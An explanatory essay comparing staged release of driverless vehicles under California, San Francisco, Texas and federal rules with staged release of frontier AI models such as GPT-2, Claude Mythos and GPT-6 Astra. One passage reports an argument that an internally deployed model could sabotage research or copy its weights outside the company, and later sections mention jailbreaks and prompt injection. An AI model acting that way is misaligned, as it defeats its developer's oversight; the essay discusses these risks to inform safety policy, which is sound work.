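# Staged release and public milestones for driverless vehicles and frontier AI models

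## What staged release means for vehicles and for AI models

Staged release means putting a risky system into use in steps. The system first operates under tight limits, such as on a few streets or with a few users, and the limits loosen only when its developer has met a condition set beforehand. Governments and companies use staged release for driverless cars and for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The practice developed separately in each field.

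### The basic terms

A *stage* is a period in which a system may operate only within fixed limits on where it is used, who uses it or at what scale. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) proposes a "driverless pilot" stage for vehicles, in which a small fleet would carry passengers for free in the evening, mainly in low-density neighbourhoods and at no more than 25 miles per hour. For an AI model, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Staged release* suggests a first stage in which users cannot fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), or in which only trusted users get fuller access.

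A *milestone* is a condition, stated in advance, that the developer must meet before starting the next stage. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a maker of ordinary-sized cars to test for at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads before applying to deploy them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rule that it would deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower for risk once safeguards were in place.

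An announced launch date is different from a staged release. A company that promises driverless rides by the end of next year has set a target date that does not depend on whether the cars are ready.

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The closest equivalent for vehicles is the level of automation at which permit rules begin to apply, but that level measures ability without implying danger. Reaching a capability threshold ought to tighten the limits on a system, unlike meeting a milestone, which loosens them.

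A *safeguard* is a measure that limits harm. In a test car, it may be the safety driver, a trained person who can take over from the automated system. For an AI model, it may be a refusal to answer, a classifier that screens requests for misuse, a restriction on who gets access, or protection of the weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy and enough hardware run the model.

The last two terms concern how a developer shows that it has met a requirement. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as the manufacturer's argument that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. The description must cover matters such as cybersecurity, maintenance and incident response. For an AI model, a developer might argue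 that the model cannot give a novice useful help with a pathogen even when its refusals fail, and include the tests that support that claim.

*Self-certification* means that a developer declares a requirement met without anyone else's prior approval. SFCTA explains that makers of purpose-built driverless vehicles may self-certify their compliance with federal vehicle safety standards. OpenAI did something similar when it rated its own o1-preview model "medium" for biological risk, a score at which its policy allowed release. A safety case is also self-certification if no outsider reviews it.

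### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Many cars on sale today steer and brake for long stretches but are not driverless. The distinction is usually based on SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by what the person and the system each do. From Level 0 to Level 2 the person drives, even if the system handles both steering and speed. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes this as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4 the system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. Driverless operation therefore begins at Level 4, although California's permit rules already apply at Level 3.

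The levels describe the role that the designers intended, not how well the system performs it. SAE International notes that a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, and a Level 4 car can drive badly. Under California law, a Level 4 car is still an autonomous vehicle when a safety driver sits in it. This makes a supervised first stage possible, because the safety driver is a safeguard and does not change the system's level.

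### Why release in stages, and what has to be true

Fifty cars with a fault will hit fewer people than five thousand cars with the same fault. SFCTA gives this as its reason for capping fleet size, and it would also restrict hours, districts and speeds because quieter streets are simpler and slower impacts do less damage. Early use also produces evidence that a test track or laboratory cannot, because situations arise on real streets and with real users that designers did not think of. A small deployment is also easier to stop, since few people depend on it yet and the operator knows where every car is.

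The reasoning for staged release holds if harm shows up early, at small scale, and in a form that someone can undo, none of which is guaranteed. San Francisco's most serious driverless incident came in October 2023, when a car operated by Cruise struck a pedestrian, then dragged and pinned her. California had already approved Cruise for paid service across the whole city, and the earlier, narrower stages had not revealed the problem.

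AI models may cause harm before the first public stage. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a capable model used inside its own company could sabotage research or copy its weights to outside hardware, possibly even during training. Tests run just before public release would come too late to catch this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, points to the privileged access that staff or other AI systems may have to these models, and to the models' use in automating AI research. If this is right, internal deployment is a stage like any other and needs a milestone before it begins.

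Delaying public release also has drawbacks. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the public still did not have it four months later. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that an early release would have been better, and that public deployment generally looks good unless one cares narrowly about human misuse over the following weeks or months. Even if one doubts that judgement, a model withheld from the public may still be in heavy use elsewhere.

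The assumption that a release can be reversed is the least consistently true of the three. An operator can call its cars back to the depot, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

The value of staging also depends on what else the developer does. *Staged release* calls it superfluous where a lab already finds dangerous capabilities in testing, leaves a margin for error, and monitors use well. The post doubted that any lab did all of this very well, and considered staging more important where labs did it badly. Staging also matters less when a new model is only slightly more capable than those already on the market, at least until a small gain is enough to enable catastrophic misuse.

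### Managing risk and proving safety

The experts who advised SFCTA distinguished two aims that permit schemes tend to conflate. "Risk management" limits the public's exposure to possible danger, while "proof-of-safety" demonstrates a system's safety outcomes with statistical rigour. SFCTA says its framework is mainly concerned with risk management, though the data it would collect could support proof of safety in the long term.

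SFCTA illustrates the difference in the same report by simulating a fictional company, Omicron. In its first three months, Omicron drove 308,638 miles without a driver and had one collision, which damaged only property. That is a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles. The limit was 132, the national average for human drivers in 2022, so Omicron failed and moved to provisional status. But a limit of 132 amounts to one collision in about 758,000 miles, so any company whose first collision comes sooner will exceed the limit, however good its cars are. By October 2024, Omicron had driven 1.3 million driverless miles, still with one collision, and its rate had dropped to 77.

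Neither figure is strong statistical evidence, but the rule is sensible risk management because an early collision holds the fleet at its current size while it drives more miles. Passing later doesn't prove that the fleet is safe. Deaths are even rarer than collisions. SFCTA's placeholder limit is 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, and its last stage opens after 5 million driverless miles. Over that distance, a fleet exactly at the limit would average about 0.07 deaths, and a fleet ten times as deadly would have roughly an even chance of reaching the last stage without a death.

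### Two origins

California's legislature passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and the DMV followed with rules for testing in 2014. Autoblog (2014) reported that a company had to register each car and driver, train the drivers, and take out $5 million in insurance. A one-year permit for ten vehicles and twenty drivers then cost $150. None of the conditions it listed set a standard for how well the car drove.

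California introduced rules for driverless testing and for deployment in 2018. The California Code of Regulations dates the deployment rules to 1 April and defines deployment as any use by members of the public, or any sale, lease or paid transport service, outside a testing programme. Cruise received the first permit for driverless testing in parts of San Francisco in 2020. The state has since rewritten its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the current sequence as testing with a safety driver, then testing without a driver, then commercial service.

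The AI history starts in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size). The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models tended to write more reliably. OpenAI worried that people would use them for fake news, email impersonation and automated abuse on social media. The delay would give its staff time to study each size before releasing the next, and give the public time to grow more suspicious of what it read.

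Between releases OpenAI watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It sorted possible abusers into unskilled people, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. Four outside institutions studied the model as well:

- Cornell University tested how far people believed its text.
- The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at use by extremists.
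- The University of Oregon worked on bias.
- The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output after fine-tuning.

The forums contained talk of misuse but no code, and the talk had declined by mid-May. In Cornell's survey, readers gave the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI cited the small gap between the last two as a reason to release the largest. However, Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also judged that its own detector, which recognised about 95% of the largest model's text, was not accurate enough to use alone.

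I put limited weight on the finding of little misuse, and Solaiman and colleagues partly shared this caution. They wrote that well-funded groups were the most likely to have the means and motive for misuse, and were also the hardest to observe. A few months with little observed misuse of a weaker model are also weak evidence about how a stronger one would be used.

The GPT-2 release also had stages but no milestones. In August 2019 OpenAI set a target date for the largest model, planning to publish it "in a few months" unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind. OpenAI said in the same post that a working detector would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If it had made that figure a condition, a detector accuracy of 95% would have prevented the November release. It did not, and readers cannot tell from its posts which result would have stopped the release.

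By then OpenAI was also losing control of the decision. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University had published a similar model. Larger language models came out before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release.

### Who opens the next stage

A car company in California needs a permit to move from one stage to the next, but AI developers still usually make that decision themselves, as OpenAI did in 2019. At the 2024 Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to develop a model further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below set thresholds. Belfield (2025) describes this commitment as voluntary in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in March 2025, nine contained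 capability thresholds, eight gave conditions for halting deployment and seven gave conditions for halting development. The company that wants to release a model usually also chooses the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results.

The contrast is real, but how much a permit demands depends on the conditions for getting it. SFCTA complained in 2025 that California let applicants certify for themselves that their vehicles could operate safely within their operational design domain (the roads, speeds, hours and weather the automated driving was designed for), and that the state had set no minimum standard of safety performance. The DMV did have the legal power to refuse a permit or to take one away, as it did with Cruise.

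## Setting the stages for driverless vehicles

A permit for a driverless fleet can require a safety driver, cap the number of cars, confine them to certain areas, hours, speeds, road types and weather, and prohibit carrying passengers or charging fares. Each limit controls a particular risk but also delays something the developer must learn before the next stage.

The middle column of this table follows SFCTA's reasons for the six limits from fleet size to weather. The rest is based on reasoning, not measurement.

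| Limit | Risk it controls | What the developer cannot learn yet |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | A person can correct the system before it hits something | How the car copes alone, and how well remote staff support it |
| Fleet size | Fewer cars cause fewer incidents and less congestion | Rare events, and faults that appear when many cars stop together |
| Area | Cars avoid heavy traffic and frequent emergency calls | How to handle crowded downtown streets |
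| Hours | Fewer people are on the road | Rush-hour and school traffic |
| Top speed | Slower impacts injure people less severely | Merging and braking at speed |
| Road type | The car needs fewer kinds of manoeuvre | Ramps, freeways and large junctions |
| Weather | The car keeps good visibility and grip | How its sensors and brakes perform in fog or heavy rain |
| Passengers | Nobody inside can come to harm | Pick-ups, drop-offs and what riders do |
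| Fares | The company has less reason to grow too early | How paying customers use the service |

The safety driver distorts the evidence more than any other limit. A supervised car effectively has two drivers, so SFCTA expects it to have fewer incidents than an ordinary car and treats a rate above a typical human driver's as a "red flag". A clean record at this stage reflects the person as well as the software, so the company eventually has to remove the safety driver to find out how the car drives alone.

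A single stalled car is a nuisance, but a power cut can affect a large fleet everywhere at once, and a company with ten cars would learn little about that problem. In December 2025 a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights, and several cars belonging to Waymo, one of the largest US robotaxi operators, got stuck in the road. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that other Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy traffic on the Fourth of July and had to be towed.

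### California's three permits

The rules California's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 set fixed stages for only some of these limits. The permits determine whether the car needs a safety driver and whether it can enter commercial use. The company proposes an operational design domain, and the DMV decides whether to approve it.

A company that wants to run ordinary-sized driverless taxis must, before using any public road, test the cars under controlled conditions that imitate each intended domain as closely as practicable, and conclude for itself that they are safe there. It then applies for a permit to test with a safety driver. The California DMV charges $3,600 for ten vehicles and twenty drivers, and $50 for each further batch of the same size. A safety driver needs three years with a valid licence, no at-fault injury crash, and ten years without a conviction for driving under the influence.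 Members of the public may ride, but only for free.

The second permit lets the company test with nobody in the driver's seat. To apply, it must have driven 50,000 autonomous miles with safety drivers, on public roads throughout the domain where it wants to go driverless. It reports those miles along with the past year's collisions, hard braking and system failures. It must also certify that the car is Level 4 or 5, and that emergency officials can reach, within 30 seconds, a remote operator who understands the car's situation. The company must keep its first permit valid as well, and it will need safety drivers again to test in new places.

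After testing for another 50,000 miles without a driver, the company can apply for deployment. By then it has completed at least 100,000 autonomous test miles, which is useful experience but far too little to establish a rate of serious crashes. The application costs $3,275 and, like the earlier ones, includes a description of the company's safety case. The California DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and it cannot approve a driverless service until 30 days after giving public notice.

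Testing permits expire after two years unless the company renews them. Only the deployment permit, which covers the stage with the most public exposure, has no renewal date. It lasts until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, although the company must still send the DMV quarterly reports on mileage and on cars that got stuck in traffic lanes.

The required mileage depends on the vehicle:

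| Vehicle | Supervised miles before driverless testing | Driverless miles before deployment | Miles before enlarging the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicle (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy truck (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

A truck maker may drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required in each of the two testing phases outside California, if it gives the DMV the same reports on them as on miles driven in the state. The other 100,000 must be in the California domain where it intends to operate. For an enlarged domain, up to 200,000 of the 250,000 required miles may be driven outside the state.

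A company with a deployment permit needs fresh approval for seven kinds of change:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on bad weather
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

An ordinary car must complete the same 25,000 miles whether the company wants to extend service by an hour or expand to a second metropolitan area. The rule requires driving throughout the intended domain, but in a large new area the car will drive few miles on any given street.

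The list doesn't include fleet size. Once the DMV has approved a domain, a company can go from ten cars to a thousand there without a new application. The DMV limits fleet size mainly as a remedy, by ordering a company to run fewer cars after something has gone wrong. SFCTA's proposal would cap the fleet from the start.

### Permission to carry passengers and charge them

A company with a DMV deployment permit still needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates commercial passenger services, before it can sell rides. The CPUC has four permit levels: free rides with a safety driver, free rides without one, paid rides with a safety driver, and paid rides without one.

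In November 2020, the CPUC announced the decision that created the two paid levels (CPUC, 2020). Cruise and Waymo received permission to charge for rides with a safety driver in February 2022. Until then, they could carry passengers only as a test and could not collect fares (CPUC, 2022). A company in good standing could convert its free-ride permit into a paid one if it also held the DMV's deployment permit. According to Inside Global Tech, the DMV's 2026 rules leave these passenger requirements unchanged.

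Because the DMV and the CPUC issue separate permits, their approvals can come far apart. In 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area for Waymo, covering the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The CPUC followed on 14 August 2026 (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). With an area this large, Waymo largely sets its own stages, and it said that it would expand gradually and prepare San Diego first.

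The second approval gave opponents a chance to object. Labour unions complained about falling labour standards and safety advocates about glitches that had blocked emergency crews, while 29 organisations lobbied in Waymo's favour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I feel safer around a Waymo.’* (2026). The second approval did not add a second measurable safety milestone. SFCTA notes that the CPUC has adopted broad goals such as passenger safety but has declined to set performance targets for them.

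### San Francisco's five stages

SFCTA's proposal would set many of the limits that California lets the applicant choose. Each fleet cap applies to a single operator and grows with the local population. The pilot cap is 50 vehicles per 250,000 residents, which allows 166 cars in a city of 830,000, roughly the size of San Francisco. SFCTA's own example rounds this to 170.

| Stage | Cars per 250,000 people | Cap for 830,000 people | Hours | Top speed | Area |
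|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | 332 | All day | 65 mph | Few or no limits |
| Driverless pilot | 50 | 166 | Evening | 25 mph | Mainly low-density residential |
| Driverless commercial 1 | 100 | 332 | Evening | 25 mph | Mainly low-density residential |
| Driverless commercial 2 | 500 | 1,660 | Midday and evening | 35 mph | Everywhere except the urban core |
| Driverless commercial 3 | 1,000 | 3,320 | All day | 65 mph | Few or no limits |

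Cars may use freeways only in the first and last stages. In the three stages between, they may drive only in fair weather, which can include light rain or fog. The first stage excludes public passengers, whereas California lets them ride free with a safety driver. Fares begin at the third stage. SFCTA would require 2 million supervised miles before the pilot, forty times California's minimum for driverless testing.

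Once the cars run without a safety driver, the maximum fleet size halves, the top speed drops by 40 mph, and the cars may operate only in quiet districts in the evening. This is good design because the company gives up its most important safeguard while the other limits are at their strictest. The next stage is also easy to interpret because the driving conditions stay the same while the fleet cap doubles and fares begin.

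The step from the first commercial stage to the second is harder to defend. The fleet cap rises fivefold, and the cars may also drive at midday, in new districts and 10 mph faster. If collisions then increased, the company and the regulator would struggle to tell which change was responsible. In SFCTA's simulation, the fictional company Omicron has a cluster of collisions in this stage and exceeds its limits for both property damage and injuries. Invented data cannot show how real cars would behave, but a real regulator could well have the same trouble identifying the cause. Opening new hours and districts first and raising the cap later would take longer but make the results clearer.

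Infobae's *Multas para los robotaxis que entorpezcan emergencias por más de 30 minutos* (2026) puts Waymo's current fleet at about 4,000 cars, with about 1,200 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Even if all 1,200 operated in the city itself, they would be under the cap for the second commercial stage but more than three times the cap for the first.

Because the caps apply to each operator separately, they do little to limit total traffic. Two companies in the final stage could run 6,640 cars between them. SFCTA cites an estimate that Uber and Lyft together had up to 6,000 vehicles on San Francisco's roads at one time in 2016, and another that ride-hailing caused half the growth in the city's congestion from 2010 to 2016. A cap per company is suited to the risk of faulty software at one company, but to control congestion the city would need a cap on all the companies together.

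### Texas and the Zoox exemption

Texas Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, requires a company to obtain state authorisation before running driverless vehicles commercially, but does not require it to progress through a series of test permits. The company declares, among other things, that the vehicle can obey traffic law, has recording equipment and insurance, and can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails. It also files a plan for dealing with emergency services. The state does not require a set number of miles with a safety driver or a period with a small fleet before authorisation, but it can suspend or restrict the authorisation later.

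A careful company can still build up slowly in Texas, and may learn faster there because it can add cars or neighbourhoods when its own evidence supports it, but a careless one can skip the early steps. The Texas approach therefore depends heavily on self-certification and on the state noticing trouble soon enough to intervene. Engadget mentions a Waymo car in Austin that blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. This is weak evidence against the Texas approach because driverless cars have obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco too.

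Federal safety standards have long assumed that a car has a human driver, but the vehicle made by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption in July 2026. The statute for such exemptions has traditionally limited them to 2,500 vehicles in any twelve months and two years at a time. It also lets NHTSA attach whatever terms it considers appropriate.

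A federal exemption can let a company deploy up to 2,500 vehicles nationally without standard equipment, but that cap does not do the job of a release stage. SFCTA points out that such exemptions do not regulate the software that drives the car. The cap also does not limit how many vehicles operate in one place. A company that put all 2,500 in a city of 830,000 people would have fifteen times as many as SFCTA's pilot stage allows. California asks for proof of the exemption where a vehicle needs one, but it still requires its own permits and has to decide whether the vehicle drives well enough.

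### How stage design fails

Stages offer little protection when their limits do not address the hazard, as when driverless vehicles block emergency crews. Engadget reports that in July 2026 NHTSA identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, and asked operators to find a solution. A low speed limit makes collisions less severe but does not keep a car from stopping in front of a fire engine. Restricting cars to quiet districts helps somewhat, and so does a smaller fleet, especially if a power cut can stop many cars at once. But California omits fleet size from its list of changes that need approval.

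California addresses this hazard partly through rules on how companies operate their cars. Its DMV lets local emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. A zone addresses the hazard better than a speed limit does, but it helps only if a stranded car can still move.

California's speed rules have a similar gap. A company approved for 25 mph could raise its top speed to 40 mph without an amended application, because only an increase of more than 15 mph requires one. SFCTA makes a rise from 25 to 35 mph part of a new stage. An increase of 15 mph should be reviewed again when the car shares streets with pedestrians.

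Heavy trucks need different limits from taxis. SFCTA would keep driverless taxis off freeways until the last stage, while California largely keeps driverless trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on direct routes between places such as depots and fuel stations. The difference is reasonable because heavy trucks are especially dangerous and awkward on residential streets.

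Companies can also avoid a state's stages by going to another state. California excluded autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, but the DMV still had to write rules allowing them (Mishra, 2026). By April 2026, California had lost considerable ground to states such as Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for testing and deployment, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The exclusion kept the risks of testing these vehicles off California's roads, but companies could still test them in other states.

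Counting out-of-state miles is a sensible response. It gives truck makers a reason to share their collision and failure data with California and spares them from repeating all of their testing. But up to 80% of the miles in each phase may come from places with different roads and weather. The out-of-state domain must be the same as or comparable to the Californian one, so the value of those miles depends on how strictly the DMV interprets "comparable". Makers of ordinary cars cannot count out-of-state miles.

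Finally, cities have little say over driverless vehicles on their streets. Before driverless testing or deployment in California, a company need only notify local authorities in writing of the roads, hours and starting date, and does not need their consent. The notice for driverless testing must also give the number of vehicles, but the notice for deployment does not have to, so a city can lose track of the fleet's size just as it starts to grow. According to SFCTA's figures, monthly trips by driverless and supervised robotaxis in San Francisco rose about 112-fold, from 3,576 in March 2022 to 400,731 in December 2024.

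As a local agency, SFCTA has an interest in the greater local influence it calls for. State control is also reasonable, because taxis cross city boundaries and a separate series of permits in every town would make it hard to operate. But cities can have a role without a veto. SFCTA wants them to receive operating data, check performance independently and advise on how to reduce risks.

From 1 July 2028, a recent California law, Senate Bill 1246, will allow local penalties when a robotaxi blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and companies will have to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure. Both measures apply only after something has gone wrong. A simpler improvement would be to state the planned number of vehicles in the deployment notice and require a new notice before the fleet grows much beyond it.

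## Setting the stages for an AI model's release

A vehicle permit limits where, when and how fast a car may drive. Limits on streets or weather don't apply to an AI model, so its developer stages a release mainly by choosing who can use the model and which safeguards apply to them. Developers often skip or combine stages.

### From training to downloadable weights

The table lists the stages from narrowest to widest access and describes the usual arrangement at each, though contracts and technical choices can change the details. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to a model that runs on its developer's servers.

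| Stage | Who gains access | What the developer can observe | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The training team | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes, by stopping the run |
| Internal deployment | Staff, and other AI systems inside the company | Whatever it chooses to log | Yes, though its own work may depend on the model |
| Outside testers | Evaluators, government bodies and invited experts | Requests and answers, plus the testers' reports | Yes |
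| Selected customers | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Requests and answers, unless the contract keeps them private | Yes, one customer at a time |
| Paying users | Subscribers to the developer's own apps | Requests, answers and account history | Yes, at the cost of complaints and refunds |
| Open API | Anyone who signs up, and the users of whatever they build | Requests and answers, but often not who the final user is | Yes, but products built on the model stop working |
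| Downloadable weights | Anyone | Almost nothing | No |

Contracts affect what a developer can observe as much as technology does. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of its Mythos models must by default let the company retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some security customers may keep an earlier agreement under which Anthropic retains no data. The company is also preparing a system that would run automated checks on data in the customer's own infrastructure.

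A developer that hosts its model can cut off one account or all of them. In June 2026 the US government briefly forced Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. But withdrawing access does not undo what users have already done. A hacker who has obtained a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) keeps it after losing the account.

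### Why nobody can recall published weights

While a developer hosts a model, every request passes through servers the developer controls, so it can screen for misuse, block accounts and replace a faulty version. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer. The developer can delete its download page, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

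Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the safeguards. Misuse classifiers and account checks are part of the hosted service, so they do not come with the weights. Refusals do come with them, because the developer trained the model to refuse, but a user can remove that behavior by fine-tuning. If researchers later discover that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

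The same independence attracts legitimate customers. Google Cloud promotes Gemma 4, an open-weight model, as offering organisations "total control over their data, encryption, and operational environment". A government agency with sensitive records may have good reason to want that control, but it leaves Google unable to watch for misuse.

Downloadable weights should therefore come last and have the strictest milestone. Testing the model as published is not enough, because users can fine-tune it and combine it with better tools for years afterwards. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it could not recall a size once it was out, so the staging protected the public only from the sizes that OpenAI still held.

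This last stage can also happen without the developer's consent if someone steals the model's weights. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's protections for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, include encrypting saved copies of its weights, called checkpoints.

### One model with different safeguards

A developer can also give different users the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos 5.2 gives vetted organisations fuller help in those areas. The two perform almost equally well on most other work. On a benchmark of scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in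 which Fable's safeguards intervened.

OpenAI has more than two levels of access to Astra. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts that the company considers higher-risk get stricter refusals, while ordinary users get the standard safeguards. A small group of testers can use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and approved defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue will be next to get this access.

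This method suits a model that is dangerous in only a few subjects. The developer can withhold exploit-writing without affecting an accountant's use of the model, and can change the rules for cybersecurity without changing those for other subjects.

The weakness is that a software filter now separates the stages. Someone without an account cannot use a restricted model, but every subscriber to a filtered model is already using the capable model, so a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the model's refusals) can give them abilities meant for a later stage. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitoring to catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

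Filters also flag harmless requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had been using Claude Mythos Preview internally for more than a month when it announced the model in April 2026. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of the large increase in capability. It instead gave access to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

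When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, it also published a condition for wider access. The company said it first needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, according to a statement quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. It planned to try new safeguards on an upcoming Opus model, which would pose less risk than Mythos.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions. Existing Mythos Preview users got Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

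Anthropic therefore stated the condition before it decided to release the model, and its plan to test safeguards on a weaker model first gave outsiders something specific to look for. But the April statement did not define how much "progress" was enough or set an acceptable failure rate for the safeguards, so nobody outside Anthropic could use it to judge whether June was too early.

The suspension in June interrupted the sequence. When the government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. By mid-November it was offering Mythos 5.2 to security teams and life scientists who applied through two verification programmes. An application process is more open than an invitation list, although Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

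### GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released the model to the public on 9 July. The US government had asked for the preview a few weeks after an executive order invited developers to voluntarily submit new models for review. In *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, McNeal (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a small group of trusted partners would get access first and that it had told the government who they were. McNeal also cites a report in The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

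OpenAI expected broader availability "in the coming weeks", and Altman reportedly told staff that this depended on the preview going well. The company's statement did not specify a test result that would have kept the model restricted, so it had published something closer to a target date than a milestone. Government approval of individual customers is an outside check on who gets access, but it does not show the public what tests the model must pass before everyone else gets access.

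### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. It slowed the release and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September it placed Astra at the Critical level of its safety policy and said a general version would follow soon. By 10 September Campus Technology described the model as broadly deployed.

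OpenAI gave the strongest cyber functions to a smaller group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that these were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name them.

OpenAI set the condition for general release long before Astra. Its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, rules out deploying a model at the "High" level until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For models at the higher "Critical" level, the same standard also applies during development. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards met the standard for release.

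The rule does not define "sufficiently", so OpenAI could use its published test results only to explain its decision. If the company had announced a minimum refusal rate in August, readers could have checked Astra's 91.5% against that minimum in September.

OpenAI also said it would expand access to the strongest cyber functions through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. It stated this condition before the next stage opened, but only OpenAI could tell when it had been met.

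### Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and described it as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A vetted group of cybersecurity experts got it first. Google also voluntarily gave the US government early access and planned to gather testers' feedback before a wider release. It removed the model's cyber guardrails for trusted defenders and its own internal teams.

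Google named the next groups in advance. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* lists them as paying API customers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, with no date. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, summarises the condition as Google being convinced that the model was sufficiently robust. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* adds the four areas that Google wanted to strengthen:

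- defences against misuse
- defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document or web page hijack the model
- monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that strays from what users intended
- the sandboxes, or sealed environments, in which the model runs

On 13 October, Google widened access to Gemini 4 Argon to include developers and businesses worldwide and subscribers to its Pro and Ultra plans, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. People on free accounts still could not use it, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

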